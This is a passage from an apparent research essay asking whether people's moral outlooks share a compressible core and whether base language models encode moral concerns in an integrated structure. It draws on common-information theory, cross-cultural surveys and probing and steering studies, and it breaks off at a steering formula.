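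But two random halves of the same population differ only by chance, so they are unlikely to leave learners that far apart. The post also includes a partial fix. For one way of constructing natural latents, small differences in prediction lead to only limited differences in the latents. The bound on those differences gets worse as the number of observations grows, but here there are only two observations, one for each half.

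The theorem is about what information a learner has, not how the learner stores it. A network could hold the map in several fractured copies, or in a form that no probe could read. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth accepts that a system could behave optimally and still "encrypt everything on the way in" and decrypt it on the way out. He thinks optimal behaviour alone can't explain why different minds have similar concepts, and suggests that selection favours solutions that still work when the parameters or the data change a little.

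### What two authors have exactly in common

Now let each observation be a single author. Two authors' answers to the same moral questions are often strongly correlated, but Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that two correlated sources usually don't share a common core that a reader could extract from either one alone.

Gács and Körner asked how much of the same information two people could compute without communicating, if one saw only the first source and the other saw only the second. This is the *common information* of the two sources. The sources' mutual information, by contrast, is the number of bits that knowing one saves in encoding the other. The joint probabilities can be put in a table with a row for each value of the first source and a column for each value of the second. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, states that the common information is zero unless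 the cells with non-zero probability fall into separate blocks that share no row or column.

Take one of the agreed questions from the two-camp example, where each author gives the usual answer with probability 0.95, and suppose the learner doesn't yet know whether the usual answer is yes or no. For two authors, Ann and Ben, the probabilities are:

| | Ben answers yes | Ben answers no |
|---|---|---|
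| Ann answers yes | 0.4525 | 0.0475 |
| Ann answers no | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |

Ann's and Ben's answers match about 90% of the time. Suppose one reader sees only Ann's answer, another sees only Ben's, and each writes down a label. The labels must always match. Ann and Ben might both answer yes, so Ann's yes and Ben's yes must get the same label. Ann might also answer yes when Ben answers no, so Ben's no must get that label too. And both might answer no, so Ann's no must get it as well. All the labels are therefore identical and carry no information.

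The same reasoning covers all 100 questions. Every author sometimes departs from the expected answer, so an author in either camp could produce any pattern of answers, and any two patterns could occur together. The common information is therefore zero, even though Ann's answers to the 70 agreed questions alone provide about 38 bits of information about Ben's. Csirmaz's proof shows that it is still zero if the two readers work with long runs of independent questions and allow an error per question that shrinks to zero.

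*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes an important exception, in which two sources each consist of a private part and an identical copy of some variable V, with all the parts independent. The common information is then the whole of V. The phrase "a core plus variations" suggests this structure, which requires every author to carry the core without a single error. But Yu and Tan also point out that the common information is zero whenever every pair of values is possible. Even one satirist or internet troll who departs from the core is enough to make it imperfect. A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so every pair of texts is possible under its predictions, and the common information between any two authors is zero.

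### Verdicts that nearly everybody shares

A defender of the consensus core can reply that requiring exact agreement is unreasonable. If 999 people in 1,000 condemn torturing a child for fun, that condemnation is a shared moral verdict in any sense that matters, and a measure that comes out at zero because one person disagrees is measuring the wrong thing.

The mathematics supports this reply. *Wyner's common information* is another measure of what two sources share. It is the least information about the two sources that a latent variable must carry in order to mediate between them. As *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes, Wyner's measure changes smoothly as the probabilities change, while Gács and Körner's can jump. Here are the values, in bits, for one question whose usual answer is equally likely to be yes or no:

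| Authors who give the usual answer | Two authors disagree | Gács–Körner common information | Mutual information | Wyner's common information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.860 | 0.979 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0 | 0.547 | 0.880 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gács–Körner measure drops from one bit to zero with a single dissenter. The other two measures hardly change until dissent becomes fairly common. Yu and Tan prove that all three are equal exactly when the part that both sources share also mediates between them, which is when an exact natural latent exists.

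Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also has an approximate version. If a mediator is exact and each observation leaves ε bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, the mediator leaves at most 2ε bits. When 99.9% of authors give the usual answer, one author's answer leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about what the usual answer is. Any other learner's mediator then leaves at most about 0.02 bits, out of a maximum of one bit. At 95% agreement, one author's answer leaves 0.29 bits, and the bound rises to 0.57 bits, more than half the maximum. So a verdict is approximately redundant across single authors only when agreement is nearly universal.

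The defender could keep the 95% verdicts in the core by pooling authors, since the majority among 25 of them would almost never be misleading. But a large enough pool also reveals which questions split the authors evenly and which views go together. Every large pool would then reveal the same full map of the population's views, so pooling can't separate the core from everything else that is true of the population. Isolating the core requires small observations, ideally of one author each.

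The core also fails to mediate if authors disagree in patterns. Suppose the learner knows that two questions divide the camps, but doesn't know which answer to the first goes with which answer to the second. With probability 0.82, an author from either camp pairs the two answers the way the camps do. One author's answers therefore help predict how another's will pair up, even if the two are opponents. A latent variable that contained only the agreed verdicts would not explain this connection, because the two authors share information about which positions go together rather than a verdict. Where camps exist, the learner needs the map even to explain what any two authors share.

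A related result gives the defender of a common core a more precise test. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves that if a latent variable is natural over a weighted mixture of models, and stays natural when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each model in the mixture. For example, if "market conditions" remains a natural latent over a set of share price models however they are weighted, then every model takes market conditions into account. If one of the models simply generates random prices, "market conditions" won't stay natural under every weighting.

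For moral writing, each camp is a model, weighted by its share of the population. The theorem suggests looking for whatever stays natural as the proportions of, say, religious traditionalists, libertarians and utilitarians change. Anything that does must be present in every camp, which is a reasonable definition of a consensus core. The camps' sizes fail this test because reweighting changes them. The test is strict, since it excludes any verdict that even one camp lacks. A defender of the consensus core might therefore prefer to leave out the smallest camps, but then somebody has to decide which camps are too small to count.

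### When the variations are small

"A core plus small variations" is the right description of a population if the differences between authors are small compared with what they share. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) analyses a problem that makes this more precise. A sender must send two strings of n yes/no answers, one to each of two recipients. The strings are random, except that they differ in a fraction ε of their places. The sender can send one common message to both recipients and a private message to each.

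If the private messages are the same length, Razenshteyn's bound implies that each bit of the common message shortens each private message by at most 1 − ε bits. A common bit therefore removes at most 2(1 − ε) bits from the two private messages and takes one bit to send, for a net saving of at most 1 − 2ε bits. This limit is one bit if the authors never disagree, and 0.81 bits if they disagree 9.5% of the time, as on the agreed questions in the two-camp example. At 50% disagreement it is zero, and the sender might as well write to each recipient separately. With many recipients, the common message adds negligible length per recipient, but each of its bits still shortens each private message by less as disagreement grows.

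How often two randomly chosen authors disagree is therefore a reasonable measure of the size of a population's core. In the two-camp population with 70 agreed questions and 30 contested ones, two random authors disagree on about 22 of the 100 questions. With 10 agreed questions and 90 contested ones, they disagree on about 46. People who answered by flipping coins would disagree on 50, so the second population has almost no core.

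But a variation that takes few bits to encode can still be large. In the fully polarised population, two camps favour opposite answers to all 100 questions, with 10% dissent within each. A learner can store one camp's table and encode the other camp as its reverse, which takes one bit per author and looks like a tiny variation on a shared template. Yet two authors from opposite camps disagree on 82 of the 100 questions on average. Either camp's table would serve equally well as the template, and the average of the two is an even split on every question, which is nobody's outlook.

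These outlooks can each be described by adding a short code to a common part, but the differences in their verdicts are not small. We can infer a shared ethic from a shared model only if the verdicts differ little, and a short code doesn't guarantee that.

The condition can also hold for some questions and not others, so a learner could have a common core for torture but only a description of the population's views on euthanasia.

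## How alike are people's moral outlooks?

If a population's moral outlooks share a core with only small variations, two people picked at random should rarely disagree. Large studies of human morality seldom report how often two people do. Most compare whole societies, variously measuring which kinds of behaviour people treat as moral matters, how they rank their values, or what verdicts they reach on particular cases. People who agree on which behaviours are moral matters, and even on which values matter most, can still reach opposite verdicts.

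### Which matters count as moral

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether seven moral rules are universal. They theorised that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so people everywhere should approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property.

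They looked for evidence in ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. Their search covered 60 societies in six regions of the world and found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

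Of the 962 moral judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired stealing openly because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

The evidence for each society is much thinner than that total suggests. On average, the researchers found approval of 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society. They found approval of respecting property in 90% of societies, but of dividing disputed resources in only 15%, or nine societies. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven (a correlation of 0.43), so Curry and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to patchy records. That's a fair explanation, but it also means that the lack of counterexamples on fair division comes from those nine societies.

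The coding is another weak point. Before discussion, agreement between the coders was 0.58 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and for fair division it was 0.14. The coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph was relevant, never about whether it was favourable, so better coding would probably not have turned up many unfavourable judgments. But the instructions made it easy to find approval, because a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough. These are thick concepts, like "murder", which describe and evaluate at once, so an ethnographer who calls something loyalty is already partly approving of it.

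The categories are also broad enough to contain serious disagreements. Respect for property appeared almost everywhere, but societies differed on who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. Reciprocity includes revenge, and societies disagree about that too. In an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, vengeance by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral imperative in 38.

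Many of the rules also apply differently to each person, since "help your group" refers to a different group for each speaker. The researchers' examples include going to war to defend one's group and avenging a relative's death. Two clans at war can both follow these rules perfectly while condemning each other's actions. A learner gains a lot by storing such a rule once, because it predicts that authors will side with their own people. But the rule's verdict on the war depends on which clan the author belongs to, so it helps the learner predict the clans' disagreement without giving them a common verdict.

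Three groups of critics replied in the same journal issue. The psychologist Paul Bloom said he has utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight, and that some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues answered that these people are outliers, because they had looked for such views and found none. Bloom also objected that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of corpses, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the examples of the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread prohibition on selling one's kidneys. Curry and colleagues expect cooperation to explain many of these cases eventually, but they list truth-telling, honesty and some forms of purity among the matters their study left open. Their study therefore did not cover the nurse's lie to the dying man or the doctor's lethal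 injection.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study from 60 societies to 256 by replacing the human coders with a word count. They listed words for each of the seven behaviours and calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from each list. The percentages differed little between regions. Region accounted for between 0.4% and 5.6% of the variation, and a society's way of getting food, such as herding or hunting, accounted for at most about 2%.

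The researchers then compared the program with the human coders on the original 60 societies. On individual paragraphs, agreement was poor, with kappas from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. The human coders had found family values in 138 paragraphs. The program flagged 579, and 469 of those were false alarms. Its estimates of how many societies show each behaviour are also usually too high:

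| Behaviour | Human coders, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (program: or generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overestimates by about as much in the new societies, so the behaviours should be about as common there as in the original 60. But the small regional differences are weaker evidence than they look. If a measure is mostly noise, any grouping will explain little of its variation, even if the groups really differ. A word count also depends more on a passage's topic than on the values it expresses. The family dictionary includes "clan" and "nanna", so a paragraph can score for family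 values just because it mentions a grandmother.

When the researchers read some of the paragraphs, they found more exceptions than the hand-coded study had. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Others described theft being admired among Greek, Pashtun and Bedouin herders and on the island of Wogeo. According to the Bedouin account, stealing an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between the seven values, in which bravery outranks property. They may be right, in which case people share the list of values but disagree about which one takes priority.

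### How people rank their values

Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how societies ranked moral values, but their impression was that the rankings varied. Family seemed to come before the wider group in some societies and after it in others.

Survey research gives more support to a common core. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used a questionnaire on which people rate 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth or obedience, as guiding principles in their own lives. Ratings run from −1, for values opposed to their principles, to 7, for values of supreme importance. The study grouped 45 of these values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each country. It covered broadly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 students in 54.

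In all three sets, benevolence ranked highest. It covers helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness, loyalty and responsibility towards people close to oneself. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came next, and power came last. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average ratings of the other nations. Among the 13 adult samples, the mean correlation was 0.92 and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. The mean was 0.90 among teachers and 0.91 among students.

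The main exception was Africa, where the correlation averaged 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples rated conformity above all other types of value and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. African nations largely agreed with one another on their ranking, with correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first and gave little weight to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi suspect that unreliable answers account for part of the poor fit, since the questionnaire worked badly in six samples, most of them from Africa and the Pacific. The only African sample among the 13 representative ones was of employed white South Africans, who had the highest correlation of all (0.97).

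Other data also show broad similarity. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that the usual ranking of values had already formed among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, though four were European and the others were the United States and New Zealand. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three data sets, the largest with 84,887 people from 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were highly rated and widely agreed on. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if each culture had its own shared view. They also ruled out the possibility that the results came from differences in how people use rating scales or from people's tendency to compare themselves with those around them.

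The ranking therefore seems to be real, but it settles few cases. Honesty and helpfulness are both benevolence values, so the author who thinks the nurse should have told the truth and the author who thinks she was kind could both put benevolence first, with identical scores. The scheme also includes types such as hedonism and achievement, which many people would not call moral. And groups with similar rankings can still have different priorities. Teachers and students had very similar average profiles (0.93), yet they differed significantly on eight of the ten types. Teachers gave more weight to tradition and security, and students gave more to hedonism and independence.

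A more basic criticism is that researchers who ask everybody about the same list can only find agreement and disagreement about what is on it. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* criticizes moral foundations theory, whose questionnaire measures one fixed set of moral concerns everywhere, because researchers who start from such a list tend to overlook concepts that grow out of a particular society's relationships. To check for such gaps in their own survey, Schwartz and Bardi invited researchers in 18 countries to add up to six missing values, and the additions all correlated with the existing types of values. This suggests that their list covers the broad goals well, but it is weaker evidence about local moral concepts, which may not fit on a list of abstract values.

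### What an average hides

All the correlations above compare averages over groups, typically of 180 to 300 people. A language model has to predict individual authors, and individuals can differ far more than group averages do.

Researchers can measure how alike people's moral outlooks are by asking many people to rate the same cases and then splitting the variance of the ratings into parts. The shared part comes from differences between the cases, since people generally agree that some are worse than others. Another part comes from some raters being harsher or milder overall, and another from differences between countries. The residual includes raters' own views of particular cases, along with inconsistency in their ratings. Separating those two would require asking the same people to rate the same cases twice.

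*Cross-national agreement on disability weights* reports a split of this kind in how panels in several European countries judged the badness of various diseases. The researchers put the question in three ways: participants marked a point on a scale, said how much of their own life they would trade for good health, or said how many patients with one condition they would have to help to match helping a given number with another. The last question, the person trade-off, is the most like a moral one because participants have to decide whose need should count for more.

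| Source of variance | Rating scale (15 disease stages) | Time trade-off (9 stages) | Person trade-off (9 stages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease, as all raters see it | 66.5% | 61.2% | 36.7% |
| A rater's general leaning | 4.3% | 9.8% | 16.4% |
| Country and panel | 3.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% |
| Residual | 25.8% | 24.9% | 33.2% |

These figures imply a correlation between any two people's ratings. For two raters from different countries, it is the shared variance divided by all the variance that affects how one person orders the diseases, excluding the person's general leaning. This correlation is about 0.70 on the rating scale. For the person trade-off it is 36.7 ÷ (36.7 + 0.3 + 6.9 + 33.2), or about 0.48, where 0.3 and 6.9 are the variance from panels and countries seeing particular diseases differently.

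If researchers average the answers of 200 people in each country, they divide the residual by 200 and leave the shared part unchanged. The correlation between the two countries' averages then rises to about 0.96 on the rating scale and 0.83 for the person trade-off. So a correlation of 0.83 between nations is compatible with one of 0.48 between people.

People probably agree more about whether blindness is worse than a cold than about whether abortion is worse than adultery. But the disease exercise still shows that the 0.92 for national rankings of values is weak evidence of how closely two people within those nations agree. If every nation contained the same two opposed camps in the same proportions, the national averages would match perfectly even though the camps disagreed.

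It also shows that nationality explains little. Even in the person trade-off, country and panel together accounted for less than half as much variance as the residual. Some researchers who map countries by their average values have instead claimed that differences between nations are much larger than differences within them. If Fischer and Schwartz are right that there is more consensus than disagreement across countries, then a model mostly needs information about an author other than their nationality.

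### Verdicts on particular cases

Words like "kind" and "unforgivable" express verdicts, and studies of verdicts find shared patterns in which features of a case make it better or worse. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* compared Russian and Western participants, men and women, and people of different ages. All of these groups judged harm used as a means to an end worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, and harm through physical contact worse than harm without it. Age, gender and whether participants were Russian or Western explained some of the variation around these principles.

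Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern of preferences in every country, but its strength varied substantially. These differences were strongly associated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones.

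People can share a common pattern of moral judgment and still disagree a good deal. Suppose that in one country 80% of people accept the sacrifice in the mildest version of a dilemma, 70% in the middle version and 50% in the harshest. In another country the figures are 50%, 40% and 25%. Both countries order the three versions in the same way, so the pattern is universal. But two people from the first country will disagree about the harshest version half of the time, and the majority verdict on the middle version differs between the countries. People here share a sense of what makes a sacrifice harder to accept but differ in how much sacrifice they will tolerate.

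A learner can represent this very efficiently by storing the ordering once and giving each author a single number, a threshold, which would predict that author's verdicts on all three versions. This pattern resembles "a core plus small variations" more closely than anything else in the data. But as with the two camps, a difference that takes few bits to store can still put authors on opposite sides of the same case.

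People also tend to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if the local authorities approved of it, a tendency called moral parochialism. Earlier studies had found it in Western cities and in several small-scale societies. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found roughly comparable levels of it in Seoul and Los Angeles, even though Koreans tended to blame the situation for a wrong and Americans tended to blame the wrongdoer's character. The effect may be universal, but it leads people in the two cities to judge the same event differently, depending on which city it happened in.

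Some moral judgments depend on a person's position in the dispute. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and the two then considered how to split the earnings. The player who had done more thought a split in proportion to work was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both cared about fairness, and a model given each player's position could have predicted both answers.

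The best evidence for a consensus core at this level concerns serious wrongs. Curry and colleagues list an earlier study that asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia about antisocial offences. It found general consensus on how far each act should be tolerated, how much official punishment was appropriate, and how the acts ranked against one another. People from very different legal and religious traditions therefore reached similar verdicts. But a list of antisocial offences leaves out much of what people argue about, so the study supports a core only on matters like theft and violence.

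On contested matters, a population's priorities help predict its members' verdicts. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites research in which a country's average value ratings predicted the moral attitudes of individuals living there. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, conclude from a literature review that moral orientations are probably universal, and that each society promotes some more than others, depending on its history, religion and institutions. If so, a learner could describe many outlooks with one list of orientations and a set of weights for each outlook, with most of the disagreement in the weights.

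### How many dimensions the differences have

The number of weights matters because it determines how much each author's outlook adds to the code. Values researchers usually use only a few. In Schwartz's theory, the ten types of values form a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, so two axes describe the arrangement. Strack and Dobewall used 98 samples from 33 European Social Survey countries to split the variance in answers to 21 questions between two such axes and a third component. One axis runs from growth to self-protection and the other from social to personal concerns. The third component is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content. People differ in acquiescence, and measuring it would help predict their answers, but it has nothing to do with morality. A compact description of people's answers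 therefore isn't always a compact description of their moral outlooks.

Curry and colleagues expect seven dimensions, one for each type of cooperation, and report that a later questionnaire supports this. Two dimensions and seven don't necessarily contradict each other, since the questionnaires cover different things. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of moral questions a person could answer.

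The differences also follow circumstances to some extent. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had folklore with more about trust, guilt and shame, and universalist values, which extend concern beyond one's own people. Enke describes his evidence that markets cause this as tentative. Even if the link isn't causal, a predictor can use a few facts about a community to narrow down its likely moral outlook.

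However, a small number of dimensions doesn't mean that people nearly agree. Principal component analysis, the usual method of counting dimensions, finds the axis along which people's answers vary most, then the axis at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. It also calculates how much of the total variance each axis explains. Its results are surprising for the two extreme populations from the two-camp example, one in complete consensus and one completely polarised, each with 10% dissent.

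In the consensus population, people depart from the usual answer to each question independently, so each of the 100 axes explains about 1% of the variance. In the polarised population, the correlation between any two answers is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in absolute value, so the first axis explains (1 + 99 × 0.64)/100, or about 64%, of the variance. Each of the other 99 explains about 0.4%.

So the analysis needs one dimension to describe the polarised population and a hundred to describe the population that agrees about everything important. Two random people in the consensus population differ on only 18 questions out of 100, while opponents in the polarised one differ on 82. If one or two components capture most of the differences in a set of human preferences, we can infer that the differences are organised, but not how large they are.

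Counting dimensions also leaves out the shared part of Baxter's formula, which here is the meaning of the axes. An axis of real moral outlooks might run from "sanctity" to "autonomy", and a learner would have to know how each of these bears on every case that might come up. That could take a lot of storage even with only two axes.

### The people who write

None of these studies sampled the people whose writing trains language models. Curry and colleagues argue that earlier questionnaire studies don't represent humanity as a whole because they relied mostly on university students, on people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, or on people with internet access. Text on the web has all of these biases. A model trained on it also learns more from people who publish more, and most people publish nothing.

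Differences in how much people write can make a shared moral core look larger than it is. Suppose that 15% of humanity rejects a verdict that everyone else accepts, but writes only 1% of the text. Two people picked at random would disagree about the verdict 25.5% of the time, but two random pages would disagree only about 2% of the time. Most of Schwartz and Bardi's samples valued independent thought highly, and that could look close to universal in a corpus with little writing from Ghana, Uganda or Fiji. Translating more of the web would not add the missing views, because the people who hold them haven't written them down.

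Selection can also make the shared core look smaller, because people write more about what they disagree on. They rarely write essays against torturing children, since nobody they know is for it, but they have written a great deal about euthanasia and abortion. Selection gives outliers extra weight too. The utilitarians who deny special duties to relatives were too rare to appear in the ethnographies of 60 societies, but utilitarian philosophers write a lot, and a model trained on their work has to represent their outlook.

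Some moral outlooks appear in writing only as outsiders describe them. Much of what a model could learn about respect for elders among the Bemba of central Africa comes from anthropologists, who wrote in English for other anthropologists. They report the Bemba's view and may not share it. To predict such a passage, a model has to keep track of both the anthropologist's outlook and the Bemba's, but it can get every word right without giving the Bemba's moral judgments any weight of their own.

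## Do language models hold morality in one shared structure?

Data on human judgment suggest what a model would need to store to predict moral writing well, but we have to look inside a real model to learn what training makes it store. Base models have separate directions for different kinds of moral concern, and these directions have a component in common. Researchers can also extract moral verdicts from base models without supplying any verdicts themselves. These results are good evidence for shared concepts, but the evidence about verdicts comes mostly from cases on which nearly everybody agrees.

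### What a probe can show

Each layer of a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called activations. In OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, the list has 2,048 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. To train a probe for loyalty, for example, a researcher collects the activations for sentences that concern loyalty and for sentences that don't, then adjusts the weights until the totals separate the two groups. The 2,048 weights define a direction in the activation space, and the further a sentence's activations lie in that direction, the higher its total.

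The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space this large, random directions are nearly at right angles, and their cosines typically differ from zero by only about 0.02. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore a real similarity, although the directions are still 78 degrees apart.

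Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) and distinguished three patterns the probes' directions could form. If the directions all nearly coincided (collapse), the model would have little more than a detector for moral content. If they were at right angles (isolation), it would distinguish care from loyalty without representing anything they have in common. If they were distinct but partly aligned (integration), it would have separate concepts with a shared component, which is roughly what the compression argument predicts.

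None of these patterns is evidence about verdicts, because a model with perfectly integrated directions could predict an approving author as readily as a condemning one.

### Six moral concerns in three base models

The three models, all from the research institute Ai2, were OLMo-2 1B, with 1.5 billion parameters; OLMo-2 7B, with 7.3 billion; and OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion but uses only some of them for each token. Each concern had 40 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concern and the other neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model, wrote candidate pairs from hand-written examples, and automated checks removed the weaker ones. Thirty-two pairs trained each probe and eight tested it.

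Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The study's main claims depend on the angles between the directions.

In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Across all its layers, the cosines ranged from 0.14 to 0.35. The averages were similar in the other two models, so all three show the integrated pattern.

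A probe that separates moral sentences from bland ones might partly learn to detect "not bland", which would make all six moral directions similar for a reason unrelated to morality. To check, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral properties: sentiment, register (roughly, how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013 when the sentence pairs were built in the same way as the moral ones. It rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, when the probes all shared one set of 40 neutral sentences. Reusing neutral sentences can therefore create a shared component, and the matched pairs mostly avoid this problem.

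The shared component may not be specific to morality. Care and loyalty are related concepts, unlike tense and topic, and six sports or six illnesses might share a component too. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional. The non-moral set includes one emotional property, sentiment, but a single property can't show whether six emotionally charged concepts would share a component. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the comparison lacks a control set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones, and leaves open whether the shared component is moral or just emotional salience.

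The six directions also span five effective dimensions in every layer of every model. Five is the most the calculation can give, because it first subtracts the average of the six directions. Six random directions would also give five, so the figure rules out only collapse and is not strong evidence that the concerns are distinct.

A more troubling result came when Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated with human raters. The new care direction had a cosine of 0.19 with the original one, and the cosines for the other five concerns were between 0.07 and 0.21. By the same method, directions for different concerns within one set of sentences had a mean cosine of about 0.4 or more. The care direction from one set was therefore typically closer to the loyalty direction from that set than to the care direction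 from the other. Some of this is noise, since there were only five scenarios for each concern, and the method used a common pool of neutral sentences, which inflates the cosines within a set. Even so, these directions seem to reflect the particular sentences used about as much as they reflect care or loyalty.

The geometry also did not match moral foundations theory, which supplied the six concerns. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will group together, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups. No layer showed this grouping. However, there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so the statistical test could not have given a significant result whatever the data. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, in 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both involve protecting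 something vulnerable, whether a person or a sacred thing. If so, the model groups concepts by how people write about them, as we should expect from a predictor of text.

In saved copies of OLMo-2 1B from early in its training, the mean cosine between the concerns' directions changed as the model learned. Before any training, it was 0.06 and the probes were no better than chance. It peaked at 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The network, trained only to predict the next token, apparently learned what the concerns had in common first and refined the differences later.

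### Dilemmas and tension

Six concerns form 15 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas for each pair in which the two concerns conflict. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, to see how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for the two concerns.

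The measure is the squared length of the part of the direction that lies in the plane. It is 1 if the whole direction lies in the plane and 0 if none of it does. If care and authority were at right angles and the dilemma direction had a cosine of 0.25 with each, the measure would be 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

The average across the 15 kinds, taking the best layer for each, was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by two concerns that the dilemma didn't involve and about 0.001 for random directions. The two conflicting concerns contributed almost equally, averaging 0.486 on a scale where 0.5 means perfect balance. Of the 15 kinds, 14 fell between 0.40 and 0.58.

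Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension between moral claims rather than a settled judgment. By this reasoning, if a model always put care before authority, its direction for dilemmas between the two should lean towards care. A balanced direction suggests that the model represents both claims. A map of disagreement would need both, since some authors will side with the nurse and others with the protocol.

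However, the experiment probably couldn't have detected a settled verdict on whether a character acted rightly. The probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they picked up whatever the 20 dilemmas of one kind had in common. The verdict may differ from one dilemma to the next, so nothing in this training would lead a probe to track it. Detecting it would require training a probe on cases sorted by verdict.

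It's also unclear what the other 88% of each direction represents. Reblitz-Richardson suggests it represents features of the conflict, such as the framing of a trade-off, but also finds that the dilemma directions probably cluster apart from the directions for single concerns because of writing style, since the dilemmas are small stories and the other sentences are plain statements. The experiment shows only that the models connect a dilemma with the particular concerns in it, and do so fairly evenly.

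### Steering a model's moral concerns

A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a model, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by changing the model's activations and watching the output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the assistant version of each.

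They used about 200 scenarios for each of five concerns and a similar number of breaches of social convention. The direction for a concern was the average activation for its scenarios minus the average for a comparison group. Before steering, they checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The labelled posts scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher than the comparison text in every base model and for every concern. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen labelled post would outscore a comparison text about 55% to 69% of the time. That is far below the near-perfect accuracy on machine-written sentence pairs, and it better reflects how clearly one direction marks a moral concern in ordinary writing.

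To steer a model, the researchers added a multiple of a direction to the activations in one layer:

h′ = h + αv

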